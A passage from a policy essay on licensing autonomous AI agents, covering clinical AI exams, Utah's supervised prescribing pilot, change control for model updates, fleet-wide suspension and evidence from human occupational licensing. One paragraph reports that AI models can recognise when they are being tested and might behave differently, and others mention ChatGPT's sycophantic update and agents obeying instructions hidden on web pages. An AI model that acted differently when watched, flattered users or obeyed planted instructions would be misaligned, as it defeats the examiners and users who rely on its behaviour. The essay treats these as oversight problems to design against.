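Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list capital and disclosure among the conditions for an AIC, but no test of the agent's business competence. The most detailed plan for an examination comes from medicine. Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 that regulators should license and supervise generative AI in health care as they do human clinicians. In April 2026 Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing procedure in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*.

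Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first take all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialist exams, and would have to do at least as well as the median recent human candidate. It would then work in the clinic under supervision until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. Its licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout, and would cover that clinic and a defined scope. For example, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

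One argument for this is that the usual rules for medical devices are written for a narrow intended use, such as finding tumours on a scan, while a clinical agent has to deal with whatever problem the next patient has. Another is about access to care, since software that helps doctors work faster can only increase what a region's existing doctors can do. Bergman argues that a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians can only be made up by software that handles some cases alone.

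Doctors' exam scores partly predict how their patients fare. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) compared exam scores with deaths among hospital patients in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about a 4% lower risk of death. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied almost 6,900 hospital doctors' scores on a later specialist exam. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Several of the second study's researchers work for the board that runs the exam, so they have an interest in the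 result.

Both studies are observational, and neither includes people who never passed the exams and never practised. They support the claim that the exams measure something useful, but they don't show that the pass mark is set at the right level.

An examiner can probably infer less from an agent's score than from a person's. A person who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost certainly read a label and notice that a patient is confused, so the examiner doesn't have to test those things. AI models that have the hard abilities don't reliably have the easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average dropped to 86%.

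If the models were right about 97% of the time overall and always right on 86% of the questions, they were right only about four times in five on the remaining 14%. An examiner who asked each question once would see a 3% failure rate and miss most of the questions that the models sometimes get wrong. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so failures should be rarer on an ordinary exam. But real users also run into these failures, because they phrase the same request in thousands of ways. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which would matter for any agent that judged a rash from a photograph.

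Patients can also cause errors. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When tested alone, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group without them. Participants left out important details and didn't always pick up a model's correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may prompt users with better questions. The gap is still a good reason to test an agent with the people who will use it.

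This is also a reason to test an agent where it will work. Bergman mentions the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned hospitals about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

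Software may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. An AI model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on the same scale, compared with 0.92 for people. The study shows that models could recognise many tests, but not that they misbehaved when they thought they weren't being tested. An examiner can reduce the risk by grading a random sample of the agent's real work, where there is no test to recognise.

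### The first hundred patients

Utah evaluates Nolla's prescribing AI on real patients from the start. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI can prescribe immediately and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but Nolla says its AI is the first in the United States to start patients on new ones.

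A test of 100 cases can expose a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in ten, 100 cases will almost certainly include several. If it makes one with one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none will appear in the first 100 cases and a 61% chance that none will appear in the first 500. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n cases without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. A clean record over 500 patients therefore suggests a rate below six in 1,000.

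That is probably good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes are mild and the patient can stop using the cream. It would be poor evidence for a drug that could kill six patients in 1,000 if the AI got it wrong. The number of supervised cases should rise with the harm one mistake can do, so the thresholds of 100 and 500 shouldn't carry over automatically to the next drug.

The weekly sample has the same limits. Suppose Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, a fault affected one in 200, and a physician checked 20. Each week's sample would have about a 10% chance of including a faulty prescription. Finding the first would take around ten weeks on average, and by then about 50 patients would have received faulty prescriptions. A sample that concentrated on unusual patients would probably find faults sooner than a random one of the same size, but part of it would still need to be random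 to estimate the overall error rate.

Reviewers can also become careless. Bressman lists automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests, among the risks of clinical AI. A physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not read the next one closely. Airports address this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check, and a regulator could mix deliberately faulty prescriptions into the queue.

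Human supervision has a mixed record as an examination. In the study by Gray and colleagues, supervisors' ratings of trainee doctors did not predict later patient deaths, though the written exam did. But the supervisors were rating general competence, and many may have been reluctant to give a colleague a low mark. Utah's reviewers have an easier task because they only judge whether one prescription was right.

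Bergman's rural clinic needs the AI because it has no doctors, but it also needs clinicians to review the AI's early cases. Remote clinicians could probably do this review. Bergman also wants each institution to set up its own oversight, test the AI on its own patients and report harm, which is far easier for a large hospital than for a clinic that can't recruit a doctor.

The clinic example is also the best argument against copying the human pass mark. Suppose the doctors can see only 600 of 1,000 patients and treat 95% of them correctly, while an AI would treat 90% correctly. If the authority requires 95%, 570 people get the right treatment and 400 get none. If it admits the AI for those 400, another 360 get the right treatment and 40 get the wrong one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong treatment does compared with no treatment, so admitting the AI could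 easily be worthwhile for acne but a mistake for chest pain.

A supervised period works less well for an investing agent. Acne patients arrive more or less independently of one another, so 500 of them are reasonably representative of the next 500. But 500 trades in a calm month all take place in the same market conditions, so an examiner would learn almost nothing from them about what the agent would do in a crash. The examiner would also need to test the agent in simulated crashes, although it might have learned about the famous ones in training.

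### When a licensed agent changes

A licensed agent can change overnight if its developer replaces the model, someone connects a new tool, or its user gives it a different kind of instruction.

If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the 500 reviews would be evidence about the old model. The state could restart the count, but companies would then have a reason to keep an outdated model. Repeating the full examination for each version has the same drawback. If the exam took three months and a better model came out every two, the licensed version would always be at least one release behind. The new version might be safer or fix a security hole that attackers already knew about.

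The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI and change after approval. Since December 2022 the law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can't release a new version under the plan if it fails the plan's tests, and the device must keep to its intended use.

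The same method could work for an investing agent. The deployer might tell the regulator that it expects to move to a newer model every two months. The plan could require each version to handle 3,000 simulated instructions without placing an order outside the customer's limits. By the rule of thumb above, a version that passed would probably break those limits less than once in 1,000 instructions. The deployer would release it to 1% of customers for a week before releasing it to everyone, and would keep the old version ready in case something went wrong.

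A change plan covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering and too eager to agree. The update had done well in standard tests and a small user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, as the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update would also have passed under a change plan with the same tests. The quick withdrawal limited the damage, so a regulator should give as much weight to the deployer's ability to reverse an update as to the tests before release.

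A plan also needs the cooperation of whoever controls the model. Robinhood can promise to test each new version only if OpenAI and Anthropic tell it when a version changes and keep the old one available. A licensing authority could require deployers to get both commitments in their contracts with model developers. Large brokerages would probably get them, but small ones might not.

Tools and instructions are harder to plan for, because the user often controls them and no examiner could test every combination. An agent that can only read a bank balance becomes able to spend the money once its user connects a payment account. A user can also give a licensed agent a reckless order, such as to double their savings by Friday, or the agent can follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden on a web page.

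The practical solution is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it has understood or decided. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's advice to consumers says that the user can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set beforehand. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that clear limits were again the main theme in the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA gave firms on November 30. A cap, such as $200 a day, works best if the bank or broker enforces it, because a confused agent cannot override a payment system that refuses the order.

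Approval protects users less than it seems to if the agent is fast. DRCF's *The future of agentic AI* points out that an agent might compare products, accept the terms and pay almost at once, which would be difficult for a user to follow. Someone who has to approve 30 steps a day may stop reading them, much as the physician might with prescriptions. Limits set beforehand work better as the number of steps grows, provided the user chose them with some care.

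The FCA deals with change mainly through continuing supervision. It plans to keep assessing services that use agents as they develop, according to Albu, and it expects companies to reconsider whether they need authorisation as they add functions. Companies therefore don't have to apply again for every update, but they are left to notice when a change matters. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, a series of discussions with companies and policymakers, but had not set a date for it by late November.

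### Suspending every copy

Suspending an AI system can remove a whole service at once, because all its copies have the same fault, whereas suspending a doctor removes only that doctor.

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Three weeks earlier, on October 2, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet when its software tried to pull it over. Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

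One crash justified stopping the whole fleet because any of the cars might have done the same thing. If one of 950 human drivers had crashed, that would be little evidence about the other 949. The recall could also repair all the cars with one software change, while retraining 950 drivers would take much longer. The case shows the value of licensing a firm as well as its software, since new code could fix the cars' behaviour but could not restore the regulator's trust in Cruise.

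Shared faults are also easier to find if somebody collects the evidence. Suppose a mistake harms one patient in 1,000. A doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year would harm about two, and each case might look like bad luck. An AI that sees 200,000 a year would harm about 200, or four a week. That is much worse in total, but a regulator who received every report could see the pattern within a month or two. If each clinic kept its own reports, it might never see more than one case. A duty to report harm to a central body is therefore more useful for software than for people.

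British and American proposals mostly attach the licence to a firm or a clinic, so suspending one licence can leave the same faulty model in use elsewhere. A register of agents has the same problem. The model's provider could switch it off everywhere, and the four UK regulators see emergency controls as part of the provider's role. But the provider may hold no licence, and switching off the model would also stop every harmless service that uses it. A regulator could at least require each licensed firm to pass on any warning about the model it uses.

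Delaware's officials would have blunter powers. They could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve it. Dissolving the company would end its business and might get its creditors paid, but the owner could run another copy of the agent through an ordinary company the next day.

Utah's stages suggest a gentler option of moving the AI back a stage. If someone found a fault, a physician could again approve every prescription before it reached a patient. At three minutes each, reviewing 100,000 prescriptions a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time doctors. Replacing the AI with full 20-minute visits would take about 19 doctors. A state could license a company only if it kept the three doctors on call, which would be cheap for acne prescriptions.

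Bergman's rural clinic has no such reserve. If it relied on a single licensed AI, its patients would lose most of their primary care the day that AI was suspended, and a regulator who knew that might hesitate to suspend it. A second licensed system, built on another company's model, would make it easier to suspend the first.

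## Does licensing raise quality? The measured effects

Utah's pilot may show how often one AI makes mistakes with acne treatments, but not whether patients do better under a licensing rule, because nobody in the state may offer the same service without permission. Economists have compared outcomes with and without licensing for human workers by studying places and years in which the rules changed.

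### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence that licensing can work comes from American childbirth between 1900 and 1940. At the start of that period, most women gave birth at home with a doctor or midwife in sole charge. Over the period, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands and clothes, caused 38% of those deaths.

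In those years, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed, at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths after a state's law took effect with the change over the same years in states without one. Deaths fell by 7% to 8% more where midwives needed a licence. At the average death rate, that is about 47 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

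A state that passed a midwife law might have cleaned up its water or promoted hygiene at the same time, so Anderson and colleagues adjusted for deaths from typhoid, a sign of dirty water, and from a kind of tuberculosis that spread through milk. They also found that deaths midwives could not have influenced, from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall noticeably when states adopted the laws. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall faster in those states beforehand.

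Some licences required very little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they were known for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required applicants to hold a diploma from a recognised school and pass a state exam. Even the least demanding laws cut deaths by about 5%. The effect looked larger where the law required a diploma, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The effect was larger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, and in states with large Black populations, where midwives delivered more of the babies. This is roughly what one would expect if the laws themselves were saving lives.

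Much of the training taught midwives what not to do. In South Carolina, they learned simple rules of cleanliness, how to recognise complications, and when to stop and send for a doctor. The number of professional midwives did not fall after the laws, so there is no sign that mothers lost access to trained help, though nobody counted the untrained women who attended a neighbour's birth once or twice a year.

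The study's main weakness is that its data don't show who attended the mothers who died. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and the whole effect came from their patients, licensing cut deaths among those patients by about 18%, which is plausible. By 1935, however, midwives attended only about 13% of births, so the same overall effect would imply a cut of more than half. That is high but not impossible, since Anderson and colleagues note that a study of trained midwives in Sweden found a 46% reduction in deaths from causes other than infection. Their estimates for infant deaths are less certain, because many other campaigns also aimed to reduce them at the time.

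The comparison group also limits what we can conclude about AI agents. Before North Carolina began licensing midwives in 1935, it required them to register and to wash their hands before touching a patient. Anderson and colleagues count it as a state without licensing in those years. They found that licensing did better than the mixture of rules in the other states, some of which had none, but this doesn't show that a register with a few firm rules of conduct would have done worse.

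Modern midwife laws seem to have had less effect on health. Kiser studied American birth records from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who are not nurses, but there was little sign of a change in the health of mothers or infants. Licensing gave these families more choice, mostly in low-risk pregnancies. Anderson and colleagues also cite research that found no effect on birth weight or birth injuries from requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision.

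### Home repairs on a platform with reviews

Someone who hires a plumber online today knows far more about the person they are hiring than a mother did in 1910. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studies an American platform where customers describe a job and professionals send quotes. The data cover more than a million requests over at least eight months. Customers could see each professional's price, reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming a licence.

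When a professional uploaded proof of a licence, the platform usually took several days to check it before showing the badge. This delay created a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with how good the professional was. A jump in hiring on the day the badge appeared would have shown that customers cared about it. Farronato and colleagues found no such jump, though they did find one after a professional's first review.

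In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. Customers may simply assume that everyone who bids is licensed, which would make it reasonable to ignore the badge. Farronato and colleagues (2024) also provide some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, which would help explain why the badge mattered so little compared with a good rating.

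A licence could still improve the work even if nobody checks for it. To test this, Farronato and colleagues graded the strictness of licensing rules for 18 occupations across 44 states and compared similar jobs under stricter and laxer rules. In Oregon, where the rules for pest controllers are about average in strictness, they must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. The rules for plumbers in Rhode Island are one standard deviation stricter and require them to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

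Stricter rules were associated with higher prices and slightly fewer quotes, but not with more satisfied customers. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness was associated with a change of about 0.2 percentage points in that share, and the margin of error makes a gain of much more than one point unlikely. Customers were also no more likely to return to the platform. On jobs with a predicted price above $1,000, stricter rules were associated with about 1.6 points more five-star reviews. This is one weak result among many comparisons and could easily be chance, though expensive jobs are where one would expect a benefit to appear first.

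Reviews are a poor measure of some kinds of quality. A customer can judge whether a roofer was punctual, but may not discover for years that the roof is unsafe. Rare disasters are also hard to detect in an average rating. The comparison of reviews covers about 122,500 hires, so if one job in 10,000 left a serious hidden danger, there would be about 12 of them. A licence that halved that number would prevent about six of them but barely change the average rating.

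Farronato and colleagues also left out every combination of state and occupation with no state licensing rules. Their results therefore apply to making an existing licence stricter, and provide little evidence about what would happen if a state abolished it.

### Dentists and the teeth of Air Force recruits

Dental health is easier to judge accurately than a roofer's work because another dentist can examine it. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of young people joining the US Air Force with the strictness of dental licensing where they had lived. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they graded each state on its exam pass rate and whether it accepted dentists licensed elsewhere. In the strictest states, dentists from other states faced extra obstacles and fewer than 80% of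 candidates passed the exam, compared with more than 90% in the most lenient states.

Recruits from states with strict dental licensing had no better teeth than recruits from lenient states, although dental care cost more in the strict states. This measure has an advantage over reviews because it includes people who rarely saw a dentist. If strict licensing made dentists better but kept some families away, the recruits' teeth would reflect both effects.

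The grading is less convincing, because a low pass rate may mean that the exam is hard or that the candidates were poor. States also differ in diet and other things that affect teeth, and a 19-year-old recruit has had little time to suffer from bad dentistry. Every state in the comparison licensed its dentists, so the study, like the one on home repairs, can't show how unlicensed dentists would affect patients' teeth.

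### Teachers: a higher floor and an unchanged average

American states have changed their rules for teachers often, so researchers can compare the effects of different rules. Many states began to require a test between 1987 and 2000. Angrist and Guryan (2003), in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, used surveys of almost 5,000 school districts in each of several years from that period. They measured quality by the colleges that new teachers had attended, including the colleges' average score on the SAT, a university admissions test, and by whether teachers had studied the subject they taught.

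The tests made it harder to enter teaching. State requirements made districts about 50 percentage points more likely to use a test, and teachers' pay rose. Yet Angrist and Guryan found no clear improvement in the quality of the colleges teachers had attended. In one group of inexperienced teachers, a subject test raised the share teaching what they had studied by 2.7 percentage points. Among first-year teachers, the gain was about half as large and statistically insignificant.

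A teacher from a good college isn't necessarily a good teacher, so the study may have missed improvements in the classroom. *Teacher Testing Standards and the New Teacher Pipeline* (Law, Marks and Stern, 2026) describes a study in Arkansas that looked at pupils' performance instead. Pupils did no better with teachers who had passed a basic skills test than with teachers who had failed it but could still teach in the state. The evidence is more favourable for tests that teachers take at the end of their training. Law and colleagues call it mixed, but many of the studies find that teachers with higher scores improve their pupils' performance in maths.

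Angrist and Guryan explain how a test can screen out the weakest applicants and still leave average quality unchanged. Suppose that what applicants for teaching jobs could earn elsewhere is spread evenly between $20,000 and $50,000, with an average of $35,000, and that better teachers could earn more. Teaching pays $50,000. The state introduces a test that fails everyone below $25,000, and studying for it costs each applicant $5,000 in time and fees. The test removes the weakest applicants, as the state intended, but it also deters anyone who could earn more than $45,000 elsewhere. The remaining applicants range from $25,000 to $45,000, so their average is still $35,000, and there are a third fewer of them.

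If the schools raise pay to $55,000, the best applicants come back and the average rises to $37,500. Taxpayers then pay for the improvement through higher salaries as well as the test.

An average hides all of this, so Larsen, Ju and colleagues looked at the whole range of teachers in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*. They studied licensing rules and teachers from 1991 to 2007, and measured a teacher's quality by the selectivity of the college they had attended. Stricter rules raised quality at the bottom of the range among secondary school teachers, and did not significantly lower it in districts with many poor or minority pupils. *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says the researchers recorded 37 kinds of requirement in every state and found that most of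 the effect came from compulsory courses in subjects such as maths, English and science.

The same study found little or no relation between teacher quality and other requirements, including minimum ages, fees and oaths of allegiance, according to NCTQ, an American research group on teaching. A measure of overall strictness, like the one for home repairs, can therefore show no effect even when one requirement is useful, because it combines that requirement with several useless ones. The teacher study has the same weakness as Angrist and Guryan's. It shows that fewer teachers came from unselective colleges, which doesn't necessarily mean that fewer lessons were bad.

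During the pandemic, several states issued emergency licences that let people teach without meeting the usual requirements. Education Week (2025) reports that in the first year afterwards, these teachers did about as well as teachers with regular licences. Massachusetts did not bring its tests back until 2023, and people who entered teaching there in later years were less effective in maths and science. This is probably because the first group consisted largely of people who were about to qualify anyway, while later entrants could include people who would have failed the tests and applied once it was clear that the rule would stay relaxed. A short suspension of a licensing rule may therefore make the rule look less useful than it is.

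In 2013 and 2014, by contrast, many states replaced an entry test for teacher training with a new one, and almost all of them adopted the pass mark that a joint panel recommended, regardless of how strict they had been before. Law and colleagues found that the change reduced the number of new teachers, but they took no position on whether it improved the quality of those teachers. An August 2026 Archbridge Institute brief on the findings says there is little evidence that the higher standards improved pupils' results.

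Many states made the accounting licence harder to get by requiring 150 semester hours of college study, about a year more than a normal degree. Farronato and colleagues, in their survey of earlier research, list Barrios's 2019 study of accountants among those that found no effect on quality or a negative one. The rule requires more study but specifies little about its content, so it resembles the fees and age limits in teaching more than the compulsory maths courses. But quality is particularly hard to measure in accounting, because most audits end with approval of the accounts whether or not the auditor looked closely.

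### Buyers who disappear from the figures

Licensing may improve the work for people who hire a licensed worker while others go without, and many measures of quality cover only the first group. Svorny's concern about amateur wiring shows how these measures can mislead. Suppose 100 households need rewiring, all of them hire an electrician, and 20 end up with dangerous wiring. A stricter licence raises prices, so only 80 households hire an electrician, and 12 of those end up with dangerous wiring. The share of good jobs rises from 80% to 85%, and reviews improve. But if half of the other 20 households do their own wiring badly, 22 houses have dangerous wiring, two more than before.

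There is some evidence for each half of this example. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of American child care in which stricter rules were associated with fewer centres but better care in those that remained. Blair and Fisher, in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, found that professionals accept a smaller share of customers' searches when the task needs a licence, the opposite of what the experts they asked had predicted. On the platform that Farronato and colleagues studied, however, stricter rules did not significantly change the chance that a customer with at least one quote hired someone. The number of customers who go without therefore probably varies a lot between trades.

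The people who gain and the people who go without may also live in different places. According to Farronato and colleagues, an earlier version of the Larsen study found that stricter rules for teachers helped mainly richer areas. The later version found no significant loss of quality in poor districts, but that doesn't mean they gained.

The midwife study avoids most of this problem because it counts every maternal death in a state, whoever attended the birth. If licensing had driven mothers to untrained neighbours, the count would still have included the mothers who died. Deaths still fell, which is a large part of why the result is persuasive.

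### Why the midwife laws worked

A simple count of studies looks bad for licensing, but it gives weak and strong studies equal weight and combines rule changes that have little in common. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a review of 19 studies by the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation. Three studies found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and twelve were unclear, mixed or neutral. The midwife study came out later that year.

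| Workers | Change in the rules | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | No licence to a licence | Deaths among all mothers | 7–8% lower |
| Home-service trades | Laxer licence to a stricter one | Reviews and return visits | No detectable change |
| Dentists | Laxer licence to a stricter one | Recruits' teeth | No difference |
| Teachers, state tests | Test added to a licence | College attended, subject studied | No clear gain |
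| Teachers, all requirements | Laxer licence to a stricter one | College attended | Fewer from the least selective colleges |

Only the midwives went from no licensing to a licence. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the result for midwives differs from the others. The first requirement can remove the most dangerous practices, which leaves less for later requirements to improve. Most AI agents have no licence of their own today, so the midwife laws are the closer precedent in this respect. They support introducing a basic requirement, but not adding more requirements after it.

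The professions rely on the example of medicine to defend licensing. Angrist and Guryan report that supporters of stricter rules for teachers, including the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, were joined by others who cited the spread of medical licences in the early 20th century as proof that licensing raises standards. Anderson and colleagues describe some supporting evidence, a study of the same decades by Law and Kim in which deaths from appendicitis fell more where states tightened their rules for doctors. Appendicitis occurs more or less at random, so healthier living is unlikely to explain the difference. But the study had data for only three years, each a decade apart, and medicine changed a great deal in between.

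Licensing also had much more scope to raise quality in medicine and midwifery than in most licensed work, because mistakes killed people and the authorities knew some simple ways to prevent them. Handwashing saved mothers' lives whoever the midwife was. No comparable rule makes someone a good teacher or interior designer. Examiners who don't know what causes good results tend to test what is easy to test.

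Reviews matter too, but only for harm that customers can see and that happens often enough to show up in ratings. A mother who died of puerperal fever could not warn other women, though her family could. But a midwife who attended five births a year and lost one mother in 150 would have had, on average, one death in 30 years, and nobody could have told from a single death whether she washed her hands.

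Few studies compare licensing directly with certification, although that is the choice a government faces. Kleiner's *Stages of Occupational Regulation* gives useful background by examining results for consumers in several occupations at different stages of regulation, but occupations such as dentistry and interior design differ in much more than their rules. Two of the studies above come closer to a direct comparison. The badge on the home-repair platform worked like a certificate, since professionals chose whether to submit their proof, and customers ignored it. That counts against relying on certificates where buyers already have reviews. In Arkansas, people who had failed the test could still teach, and their pupils did as well as other teachers' pupils, so a ban based on that test would have kept out adequate teachers. Neither study covers the case where the test is good and buyers have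 no other information.

### The shopper, the manager and the investor

The household shopping agent is most like the home-repair trades, because users can judge most purchases and rate the agent. Ratings already provide much of the quality control for plumbers, so a strict entry exam for shopping agents would probably add little. Ratings won't reveal that the agent left out a cheaper sofa, or that it did so because another shop paid a fee. A licensing exam might not reveal this either, because the fee may change a month after the exam. Regular checks that compare the agent's choices with what was available would suit this problem better.

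Whether licensing would help with an agent that manages a company depends on the company. The losses at Andon Labs' café fell mostly on its owner, but if the agent in charge stored food badly, customers could fall ill without knowing which meal was to blame. Food hygiene is like midwifery in that inspectors know which precautions work and can check them. Restaurants already have to follow hygiene rules, whoever manages them. A licence for the agent would help only if it prevented something that existing inspections miss, such as an agent recording safe temperatures for a refrigerator that has broken down.

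Some kind of entry requirement is easiest to justify for the investing agent, although the case for an exam in investing is weakest there. Losses can be severe, and reviews are nearly useless because they mostly measure luck. Suppose a good agent beats the market by two percentage points in an average year, while chance typically moves its result by ten points in either direction. A customer would need about 100 years of returns to be reasonably sure that the agent was better than the market. Reviews from thousands of customers would not help much, since their agents all traded through the same years.

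An examiner would face the same problem. But the midwife laws set a few precautions and specified when midwives should stop and call a doctor, so they did not depend on identifying the most gifted midwives. The equivalent for an investing agent would be to stay within the customer's limits, refuse instructions hidden in web pages, and hand control to a person when it can't interpret the market's behavior. A regulator could test all of these in a simulation.

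The comparison with human licensing holds better for a customer's own losses than for a market panic. A midwife's clean hands protected her patient whatever other midwives did, but if a shared precaution led thousands of investing agents to stop trading at once, the market could be left without buyers. None of the studies of human licensing measured this kind of danger.

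## Who asks for licensing and who writes the standard

An exam for investing agents could test a few precautions, as the midwife laws did, or it could include requirements that only established developers can afford to meet. Legislators would need advice on which requirements matter, and most of the people who understand these agents work for the companies that sell them.

### Small losses and large gains

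In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit.

Suppose a licence lets developers of investing agents charge $1 a month more, and 2 million people use such an agent. Each user loses $12 a year, and if five developers hold licences, each takes in almost $5 million more. A user has little reason to spend an evening on the draft law to save $12, while each developer can pay several people to work on it full time. An essay in ProMarket (2021) uses the economist Anthony Downs's term for such users, "rationally ignorant", and adds that people who don't know what to ask for can't have much political influence.

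Elections do little to correct this. Stigler argued that a legislator who refuses ten large industries the laws they want makes ten well-funded opponents, and can't stay in office on the support of people who each mildly dislike one of those laws.

He also explained why an industry would rather have control over entry than a subsidy. A subsidy attracts new sellers, who take a share of it, while a licence keeps them out and raises prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

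A rule can restrict competition without explicitly restricting entry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. A heavy truck wears out the road just as much on either route, so the lower limit seems to have protected only the railways.

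The theory also predicts that sellers will fail to get licensing when buyers are few and organised, because those buyers will oppose it. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock, where farmers were vets' main customers, licensed vets later than other states did. But he called his licensing results "not robust", and over half of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

If he was right, the household and investing agents are the most likely to end up with a licence they don't need, because their users are scattered. An agent that ordered stock for supermarkets would instead have a few large customers with their own lawyers.

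### What predicts a licensing law

Carollo and colleagues have much better data, with the dates of American laws for more than 250 occupations. From written descriptions of each job, they scored how serious the worker's mistakes could be, how complex the tasks were and how much contact the worker had with the public. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on any of these was 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to be regulated by a state in 2020.

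The type of regulation also fitted the problem to some extent, although about 96% of the policies in this comparison were licences. States tended to license work that was both risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not risky, and register work that was risky but not complex.

Lobbying also mattered. The researchers identified when nine professions, including accountants, nurses and pharmacists, founded an association in each state. Within five years of the founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the profession than a state without an association. Before the founding, the likelihood of regulation had not been rising faster in the states that gained associations. Civil engineers were an exception, and their national society had opposed licensing and worked to defeat several bills.

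Competition had a similar effect. Before 1940, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when a wave of immigrants was about to enter it. Many of the laws required American citizenship, which does not show whether someone can do the job. This weakens the argument that customers needed more protection because they found foreign training harder to judge.

The link with risk doesn't prove that legislators were trying to protect consumers. Sellers also profit from rules that buyers value, so they would lobby hardest for licences in risky occupations even if politicians cared only about donations. The model that Carollo and colleagues use also predicts that the standard will be too strict if the lobbying sellers can meet it more cheaply than everyone else. They often can, because most licensing laws exempt at least some existing workers from the new requirements.

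The same data weaken the warning that registration tends to turn into licensing, because the tendency was strongest in the early decades. Before 1940, a state that already registered an occupation was about 2 percentage points more likely to license it in any given year, at a time when the average yearly chance of licensing was 1.5%. The effect was much smaller from 1941 to 1979, and there has been no clear effect since 1980. A register of AI agents could still turn into a licensing requirement, but recent history makes this look less inevitable than the whole record since 1870 does.

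Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, defend the consumer-protection account of licensing from 1880 to 1930. They point out that most of the evidence for capture fits both theories. Stigler expected occupations concentrated in cities to be licensed earlier because sellers close together can organise more easily. Law and Kim also find that urban states licensed earlier, but they explain this by the fact that people in a city can't judge a doctor by reputation as villagers can.

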